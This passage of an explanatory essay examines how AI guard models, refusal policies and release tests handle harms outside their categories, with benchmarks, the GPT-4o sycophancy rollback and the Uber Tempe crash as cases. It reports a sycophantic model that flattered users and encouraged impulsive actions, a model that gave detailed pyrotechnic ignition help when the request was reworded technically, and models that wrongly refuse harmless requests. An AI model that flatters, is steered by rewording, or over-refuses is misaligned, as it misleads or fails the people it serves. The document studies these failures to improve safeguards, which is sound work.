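| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general model) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4V-9B (general model) | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained on edited images | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

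Llama Guard's perfect score on L1 is no achievement, because "safe" is always the right answer there. It detected no violations under three of the other policies. GLM-4V-9B tends the other way and labeled no images safe under L1. That tendency helps under L5, where flagging every image would give a precision of 59%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 74%. No model in the table reaches that F1, so the L5 results are weak evidence that any of them understood the policy.

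QwenGuard, which was trained on LlavaGuard's training data, scores 84.6% on LlavaGuard's own test, compared with 57.1% for the general model Qwen2.5-VL. On SafeEditBench, however, QwenGuard does worse than Qwen2.5-VL under all five policies. Training on one list seems to have made it better at applying that list and worse at applying others.

Piao and colleagues trace much of the damage to supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the labels in its training data. When they fine-tuned a model on L1 alone, it learned to call everything safe and scored zero under the other four policies. When they used the same L1 labels for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts, the scores stayed close to those of the untrained model.

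Their own guard, SafeGuard-VL, separates recognising harmful content from applying a policy. It first learns to describe about 100,000 images, including the harmful details its base model tends to leave out. Reinforcement learning then trains it to judge images against a written policy. The complete version raised the overall UnsafeBench score from 41.7% to 72.2% and reached 50.6% on hate images.

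The variant in the table skipped the descriptive stage and was trained on edited images made the same way as the test images. It scored seven points higher than Qwen2.5-VL on L1 and about two points higher on L2 and L4, but lower on L3 and L5. With so few images, a two-point difference may reflect only a handful of verdicts. The benchmark gives stronger evidence that fixed-list training harms adaptation than that SafeGuard-VL fixes the problem.

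### Rules supplied at the moment of use

An in-context policy puts the list of harms in the model's input instead of its training. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language and sends them with each message, so they can change the policy by editing a document. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and a smaller model called DynaGuard work this way. YuFeng-XGuard has a built-in list of 28 categories, but the operator can add categories and widen or narrow existing ones. SingGuard also has a built-in list, which the operator can replace completely.

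SingGuard's most thorough mode checks the policy one rule at a time and marks each as hit, not hit or not applicable. It returns "unsafe" with the title of the rule that matched, and "safe" only after checking every rule without a match. Its developers trained it on the same content under different policies so that it would apply the policy it was given instead of relying on previously learned judgments. For example, a message might be unsafe under one version of a rule but safe under another that adds an exemption. YuFeng-XGuard's developers used the same technique.

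The approach works reasonably well for new rules that are specific. On a test with new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 of 91% for its own model and 77% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. Both had a precision of 99%, so they differed in how many violations they missed. Both did worse when the boundary of an existing category moved. F1 was 75% and 67%, and precision fell to 65% and 52%, which suggests that the models often kept enforcing a rule after the operator had narrowed it.

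Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples in four equal groups. In one group, a new rule banned content that the built-in list allows. Given this rule, SingGuard caught 57.0% of the examples in this group in its thorough mode, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, caught 38.0%.

Another group of test cases is closer to the problem of an unlisted harm, because it pairs content that the built-in list treats as unsafe with a policy in which no rule covers it. The test counts "safe" as the correct answer, and SingGuard gave that answer 72.2% of the time. It flagged the content in the other 27.8% of cases, which count as errors, although an operator who worries about gaps in the policy might want those alarms. A guard therefore gets better at this task by learning to ignore harms that the operator has not written down. The developers acknowledge that under their design "uncovered risks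 may still be labeled safe".

SingGuard can also stop before it has checked the rules. The thorough mode takes about 7.3 seconds per item, so a hybrid mode first writes a single verdict word, $y_0$, and computes its confidence in that word:

$$s(y_0) = \frac{p(y_0)}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to each word. If $s$ reaches a chosen threshold, the model stops, which reduces the average time to 0.67 seconds. The formula ignores the probability of every other word, so it again forces a choice, like a softmax with only two classes. If an odd input led the model to give "safe" 2%, "unsafe" 0.1% and everything else the remaining 97.9%, the computed confidence in "safe" would be 95%. Training on the output format should make this rare for familiar inputs, but the formula doesn't prevent it for unfamiliar ones.

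### SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of in-context policies. It has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. The guard must name every rule that the conversation violates, not just label it "safe" or "unsafe".

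At level L0, the rules are independent. Some apply to the conversation, and others concern the same subject but don't apply. L1 adds exceptions that can cancel a violation and conditions that can create one. In one privacy example, the user's plan to include location data in a research project triggers a requirement for written consent. L2 rewrites the policy in the vocabulary of an invented framework, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety rules.

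Language models wrote the conversations and the policies. For each policy, the three models that had not written it decided the correct labels by majority vote. Experts then reviewed random samples and agreed with more than 90% of the labels, so some labels may be wrong. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of rules.

| Model and method | L0 | L1 | L2 |
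|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the best model because it leads on their main measure, which gives credit for nearly correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 has slightly more exact matches at L0 and L2. The specialised guard fell almost to zero at L1 when it had to read the whole policy, but recovered to 42.3% when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, along with the other rules that affected it. It could apply most individual rules but had more trouble tracking how they fit together.

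An exact match requires a correct judgement on every rule, so a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The average policy has 16 rules at L0, 29 at L1 and 33 at L2. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's results would correspond to judging about 96% of rules correctly at L0 and L1, and 94% at L2. By this rough calculation, the longer policies alone could explain the fall in exact matches between L0 and L1, and only the invented framework makes the individual judgements noticeably worse. An average conversation violates about six rules, so a guard that misses one would usually still block it.

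Some of the mistakes would matter in use, though. At L0, the models often reacted to keywords and overlooked who had said them or in what sense. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. At L1, models tended to apply an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition. Extra reasoning helped with the harder policies. At L2, GPT-5.5 scored 14.5 points higher on the partial-credit measure at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest.

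All of these scores measure how well a model follows a new written rule. SafePyramid doesn't test whether a model can notice a harm that no rule covers. Even at L2, where every term is unfamiliar, the policy defines what counts as a violation. A model with a perfect score could compare the man's request with every rule, find no match and correctly report no violations.

In-context policies help once someone has discovered the harm. After the daughter's complaint reaches someone who understands it, the operator could add a rule against writing as a dead person to influence their relatives. The guard could apply that rule the same day, while a fixed-list model would need new examples and retraining. An operator could also write a catch-all rule against any other serious harm, similar to a "none of the above" option, but a guard's score on specific rules is weak evidence of how it would apply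 such a vague one.

### Routing to specialist guards

Mo and colleagues propose dividing the work among several models because, they argue, a single guard has to learn conflicting boundaries. For example, an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a rule for agents, but may not meet any definition of harmful content or a cyberattack. Their system, RouteGuard, has five small specialist models, one each for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A separate router model processes each conversation and selects which specialists will examine it.

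If $R(x)$ is the set of specialists that the router chooses for conversation $x$, and $E_i(x)$ is the set of violations that specialist $i$ finds, the final answer is everything that any of them found:

$$V(x) = \bigcup_{i \in R(x)} E_i(x)$$

The system returns "safe" when $V(x)$ is empty, which happens if the router selects no specialist or if every selected specialist returns "none". Training encourages both outcomes for anything outside the 15 categories, because the router learns to select a specialist only if the conversation contains a violation in that specialist's area, and each specialist learns to return "none" if it detects no violation in its own area.

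The router might select no specialist for the man's request because the message looks like creative writing. It might instead select the specialist in social risks, which would check for violations such as hate speech and find none. The result is the same, but in the second case an operator could log the conversation. Somebody could then read a sample of the conversations that the router sent to specialists and the specialists cleared. Mo and colleagues don't propose this, and the log would miss any conversation that the router sent to no specialist.

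RouteGuard's advantage is small on the categories on its list. Its largest version averages an F1 of 71.0% across categories, compared with 70.5% for the best single guard trained on the same data. The specialists are clearly better in some areas, such as agent safety, where the smallest specialist scores 94% and a single guard of the same size scores 81%.

The modular design is more useful once a new harm has a name. Developers can train another specialist on examples of it and leave the existing ones unchanged. They then retrain the router on data from the new area and, in the experiment, a 20% sample of data from all areas. When Mo and colleagues added five areas one after another, this method preserved performance better than repeatedly retraining a single model, which lost some of its ability to name the earlier categories. But someone must still recognise each new harm and collect labelled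 examples of it before a specialist can be trained.

Mo and colleagues also tested the system on two datasets held out of training. Overall F1 for naming categories fell from 72% to 53% for the largest RouteGuard, and from 72% to 23% for a single guard based on Qwen3Guard. The datasets came from new sources but contained harms from the same 15 categories, so the drop shows how much trouble guards have with familiar harms in unfamiliar wording. An experimenter could imitate a novel harm more closely by removing every example of one category from the training data, including examples filed under neighbouring labels, and then recording how often the guard labelled that harm "safe", flagged it under another category or escalated it.

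## Refusal rules and release tests with no category for the harm

If the guard model passes the man's request, the chatbot still has to decide whether to write the letters. Its developer can train it to help unless a rule forbids it, to refuse unless a rule allows it, or to use its general judgement. Most assistants combine these approaches, but companies differ in which one they rely on when no rule applies.

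### Requests that no rule names

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, makes helping the default. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority, in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, requests from users, and guidelines that give way when the context suggests something else. The assistant should gather every instruction that might apply, drop those that conflict with a higher one, and follow the rest.

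A user's request is an instruction, so the assistant should carry it out unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts with it. OpenAI adds that the assistant should never refuse unless the chain of command requires it. The assistant therefore treats a harmful request that no rule covers the same way as a harmless one.

The limits are in the chapter "Stay in bounds", which OpenAI describes as a "currently comprehensive snapshot" of the situations in which the assistant should hold back. One rule there forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person. In OpenAI's example, the assistant should decline to write a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour, John, to turn him against the mayor. The man's letters exploit his former partner's grief in much the same way, but their aim is personal, so this rule doesn't cover them. OpenAI also makes a broader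 commitment not to allow the use of its models for targeted manipulation, and a model could arguably refuse on that basis. But that commitment is in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model.

The Model Spec still leaves much to the assistant's judgement. If a user pastes an error message with no instruction, the assistant should work out what the person wants. It must also decide how much detail on a risky subject is safe and whether a fact about somebody is private. If a request is ambiguous, it should assume good intentions. An assistant that can send emails or delete files should be cautious when the user's goals are unclear. If two root rules conflict, the assistant should do nothing.

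Most of these judgements are about what a request means or how an existing rule applies. The assistant has less room to decide that a new kind of harm deserves a refusal. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, which mostly cover teenagers and make smaller clarifications, and mention no change to this default.

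Anthropic relies more on judgement in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its models to think and behave. The previous constitution was basically a list of individual principles, according to The Decoder. The new one keeps a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, such as never providing meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). For most other decisions, Anthropic sets out factors for Claude to weigh, partly so that it can act well in situations that rules "might fail to anticipate". The company compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals instead of giving them a rigid checklist. Claude could therefore refuse the man's request because the letters would deceive the daughter, even if no rule mentions dead parents.

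Refusing by default would make a general chatbot almost useless, since most requests match no rule and are harmless. It works better in narrow products. OpenAI gives the example of a recipe app's assistant, which should turn down a question about sports news because it is off topic. The same assistant would also turn down the letters, without having to recognise any harm in them. Security engineers call this design a fail-safe default.

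### Safe completions

An assistant can wrongly refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. OpenAI's older training method made both errors likely because it taught models to treat every request as either safe or unsafe, and so to comply fully or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. Asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was plainer, although both versions asked for the same figures. The model would therefore refuse a fireworks technician who used the plain wording and help a bomb-maker who used the technical one.

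Their alternative, the safe completion, gives as much help as the safety policy allows. In the first stage of training, a model learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. If the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it, the model gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely meet any part of the request, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

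The second stage uses reinforcement learning. One scoring model rates each response for helpfulness, $h_i$, and another rates how well it follows the safety policy, $s_i$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by offering a useful alternative. A severe violation makes $s_i$ zero and cancels the reward however helpful the response is, but a milder one only reduces the reward. The table applies the formula to invented scores.

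| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting a charge | Full technical details | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Igniting a charge | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Igniting a charge | General safety advice and professional standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Letters from the dead mother | The letters | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Letters from the dead mother | Offer to help him write in his own name | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

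For the first request, the partly helpful answer earns by far the highest reward. For the second, writing the letters earns the most, because they violate no written policy and so get full marks for safety. Yuan and colleagues assume that every training prompt already has a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and a specification of what counts as safe. Their method gives the model an option between refusing and fully complying on subjects that OpenAI has already marked as risky, but it doesn't help the model find new ones.

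A broadly worded category might still cover the letters. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse prompts that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the newer one, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A model may describe common methods of car thieves in general terms but not give targeted help. The letters would make the man's plan easier, so the result depends on whether the scoring model classifies that plan as harmful.

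### Measuring the two errors

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. They tested all four on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a separate study of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

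For harmful compliance, these reviewers judged about 15% of o3's answers unsafe, compared with 10% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the matched pair, the figures were 13% with refusal training and 10% with safe completions. Unsafe answers were also less serious in an automated assessment of answers to biology prompts, where 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

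The evidence on wrongful refusals is less direct, because the study measured helpfulness rather than counting those refusals. The reviewers found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%, and the two tied in the rest. An automated grader scored safe answers from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal. On 620 biology prompts, some of which only looked dangerous, the model with safe completions scored about half a point higher than its matched counterpart and was equally safe.

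These gains overstate the reduction in wrongful refusals. In the matched pair, the largest improvement on the main set of prompts was more than one point, on malicious requests. Refusing those requests was correct, and the model gained by adding warnings or alternatives. The improvement on harmless prompts was small, though statistically significant.

None of these figures measures how often a model complies with a harmful request that no category covers. The automated safety grader checks each answer against the policy for the prompt's category, so it would pass an answer whose harm the policy omits. The human reviewers could have objected to such an answer, but they saw only prompts on subjects that OpenAI had already listed. The severity grader also worked without the policy, but its main results cover only answers that had already failed the policy check. Yuan and colleagues report severity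 ratings for all answers in an appendix. Similar ratings of answers to prompts outside the safety categories would come closer to measuring unlisted harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also miss a harm when it tests a whole model before release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

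OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks a new model version had to go through. Automated evaluations covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Expert staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A small share of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by ratings, preferences and usage.

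OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not part of the release process. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. This may have been misrouting, because the testers had noticed a real problem but described it in terms that made it sound like a matter of taste. OpenAI then had to choose between these impressions and good results from the automated evaluations and the A/B test. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

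The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the fault. One of the training changes had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on it.

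OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but the company's release tests didn't cover it. A harm can therefore be included in a company's rules for model behaviour and still be missing from its release tests.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, then changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company then started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers test some models early, and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. In October 2025 it expanded the Model Spec to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added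 a root-level section on emotional reliance.

In June 2025, a few weeks after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini that it had released less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The company could track this problem by counting flags, whereas with GPT-4o it had to interpret usage and complaints.

### Risks outside the tracked categories

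AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to test for certain severe dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks from the most advanced capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the company describes extensive testing for these risks before launch. In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that its process for general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked.

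Red teaming, in which people try to make a model fail, is the part of OpenAI's process most clearly meant to find unlisted dangers before release. The company does it for frontier models and for products that introduce risky new features. The GPT-4o update was one of a series of routine improvements, and OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle. If staff classify an update as minor, they may skip the red teaming that could reveal an unexpected harm. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since one of its stated lessons was that there is no such thing as a small launch.

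OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it notice subtle or emerging problems. So in practice, the default action for an untracked risk was to release the model and watch. This can work for a fault that millions of people encounter within days and the company can reverse. It works less well for the letters, which nobody is likely to report to the chatbot's developer. A framework limited to severe harm would probably exclude the letters even if somebody had thought of them, because each case hurts only a few people.

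OpenAI's promise to block launches on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" allows it to stop a release over an untracked risk, even when a tester who finds something wrong has no established test to prove it. The promise still depends on managers giving that tester's impression enough weight when every number looks good, which they did not do in April 2025. Anthropic makes a different commitment, to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the reports it publishes on its models, called system cards. Disclosure helps outsiders find gaps but does not by itself delay a release.

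### Judgement in place of categories

If models can exercise judgement, developers might not need lists of harms at all. The best reason to think so comes from Anthropic, which argues that specific rules can work badly in situations their authors did not anticipate. The GPT-4o testers show that judgement can notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it, although they were people, not models.

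Judgement is much harder to audit. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks its models against written rules. Guo and Wolfe divided the Model Spec into 225 clauses and tested them with 596 short conversations, each with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

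These scores are limited because the conversations are simple, there are fewer than three per clause, and the top scorer is also the grader. The two-point gap between the best models amounts to about 12 conversations. But anyone who disputes a result can look up the clause and argue about it. By contrast, an auditor assessing whether Claude was right to write the letters, or right to refuse, would first have to decide what good judgement requires, and two careful people might disagree about that.

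Anthropic accepts that rules make a model's actions more "predictable, transparent, and testable", and gives this as a reason to keep hard constraints for the highest stakes. OpenAI makes a stronger case for rules, arguing that intelligence alone can't settle questions of value, and that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse. But the contrast can be exaggerated. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany points out that the constitution also contains definitions, worked examples and ranked priorities, which outsiders can use to assess Claude's decisions.

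As with SafePyramid, though, a model could get a perfect score on Guo and Wolfe's test and still write the letters. A model that uses judgement has an advantage here, but only if it recognises the harm. The two questions about the pyrotechnic charge show how easily a model can fail to do so, even when a policy covers the harm.

Sometimes the facts needed to recognise a harm are missing from the conversation. OpenAI notes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what the person will do with an answer. The man could ask for a warm letter from a mother who hopes her daughter will give an old relationship another chance, without mentioning that the mother is dead. The chatbot would have little reason to refuse, whether it followed a rule or used good judgement. A more capable model might ask who the letter is for, but the man could lie in his reply.

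Even when Claude judges a request correctly, a company needs categories to learn from the case. If the record showed only that Claude refused the man's request, staff could not use it to collect similar cases. WildGuard's yes-or-no output has the same problem. The man could take the same request to another chatbot, whose developers would have no reason to expect it.

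## What the system does with a case labelled "other"

Adding an "other" label to a taxonomy does not make a system cautious about the cases that receive it. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's software had a label for unknown objects, which it applied to her more than once, and it predicted that any object with that label would stay still.

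The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the label and the predicted path at each stage of the last six seconds before the crash.

### From label to predicted path

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

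The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" because their direction of travel was unknown. It treated them as static and considered them possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but if it kept labelling someone as a pedestrian, it could predict from their measured velocity that they would cross.

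Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label. A moving object just relabelled "other" had no goal and no usable history, so the software had no basis for predicting that it would move.

Herzberg was about 350 feet ahead when the radar first detected her, and the car was travelling at 44 mph. She was walking from the car's left to its right.

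| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, with no tracking history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, with no tracking history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
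| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never predicted that she would walk across the road. The "other" label was especially harmful 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the car's lane. Because the software predicted that the object would stay still, it planned to steer around it to the right, the direction she was walking. When the label changed back to bicycle 0.3 seconds later, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

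Still, the system labelled her "other" for at most about 2.4 of the 5.6 seconds. The named labels also led to wrong predictions, because when the system labelled her "vehicle" or "bicycle", it assigned her the goal of ordinary traffic in the next lane. Losing the tracking history made both kinds of error worse, because a few consecutive positions would have shown something moving sideways across the road, whatever it was.

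### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then began what Uber called action suppression, which held back the brakes for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took control.

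Uber told the NTSB it added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, describes the car as alerting the operator when the delay began. According to the final report, the alert came only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

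Even then, the design allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision. If maximum braking would only reduce the force of the impact, the car was to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows what earlier braking could have achieved. At the start of the delay the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and, judging from its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared over that whole distance, its speed at impact would have been

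$$v = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 18 mph. But Uber's other limit meant that braking had to build up over more than a second. Allowing for this, the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little, because the rule that kept the braking smooth also kept it weak.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British test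 centre Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

### Probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause of the crash, rather than the label. It found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show at the time, and while the car was moving she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

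The investigators listed as contributing factors that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, had overseen its operators ineffectively, and had no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. They attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. They also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department.

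The labelling problem comes under risk assessment. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. Its staff knew about the hazard, but the software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. OpenAI made a similar mistake when its written rules discouraged sycophancy but its release tests did not cover it.

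The design also relied on the operator to deal with whatever the software couldn't handle. In autumn 2017 Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at spotting failures when an automated system rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, so she may have come to expect nothing to happen.

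### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later. By then the software kept an object's previous positions when its label changed. It could also treat a pedestrian outside a crosswalk as intending to cross the road. Uber had removed action suppression in stages, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and each car again carried two operators.

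Assigning pedestrians the goal of crossing the road corrects one omission. Keeping an object's tracking history is more broadly useful, because the software can then respond to the object's movement before settling on a label. This helps with any moving object that is hard for the software to label, including kinds that no engineer has thought of.

Uber simulated the crash with its driving software from September 2018. In the simulation, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging but is weak evidence about other unusual objects, because the engineers already knew which case they had to solve.

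The evidence on false alarms is limited too. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Before the crash, it had tested at up to 45 mph.

### Permit by default or deny by default

A general rule in computer security is that a system should list what it allows and deny anything the list does not cover. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "fail-safe defaults" in their 1975 list of eight design principles. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides on those principles, gives the rule as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

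As in content moderation, people tend to notice when a system wrongly refuses something, but not when it wrongly allows it. If a company lists who may open its payroll files and forgets a new clerk, the clerk complains the same day. If it instead lists who may not open them and forgets a dismissed employee, that person keeps access and has no reason to report it.

Most guard models allow requests by default, so the man in the earlier example gets his letters. Similarly, when Uber's software labelled an object "other", the car kept going unless the object was directly in its path.

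The safe default isn't always obvious, though. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. The door has to keep strangers out and let people escape a fire, so its designer must consider both the harm if it opens when it shouldn't and the harm if it stays shut when it should open.

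Refusing to open a file usually leaves it unchanged, but a car that brakes hard for a harmless object may cause a crash. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those came after a test car braked unnecessarily, but the figure makes Uber's concern about false alarms easier to understand.

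The investigators accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system under development. They objected that Uber had combined the delay with a design that would not brake if braking could only soften a collision, and had also switched off Volvo's system. Each decision had a technical reason, but together they left the operator as almost the only protection.

Uber could also have chosen a milder default action. The car could have slowed slightly, or alerted the operator, whenever a nearby object's label kept changing. False alarms would then have caused a brief delay or distraction rather than an emergency stop. Too many alerts would have annoyed operators, who might have begun to ignore them.

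Public reporting can also discourage caution. California requires companies to report each year how often their automated systems disengage and hand control back to a person. Critics cited by the NTSB point out that a company could improve its figures by making its system disengage less readily.

### Unlabelled tools in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, provides a more recent example of a cautious default. In MCP, a program called a server offers tools for tasks such as searching email or deleting files, and the application that uses them is called the client. Since March 2025, servers have been able to describe each tool with short labels called annotations.

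In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project sets out four of these labels and the value that applies if the server leaves one out:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may be destructive, not just additions | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
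| openWorldHint | It interacts with an open set of outside entities | True |

A client should therefore assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy data, is unsafe to call twice and may bring in untrusted content. Each default is the riskier of the two values, so an annotation can only make a tool look safer. This also protects against dishonest servers, because a client that ignores an untrusted server's annotations is left with the most cautious description of every tool.

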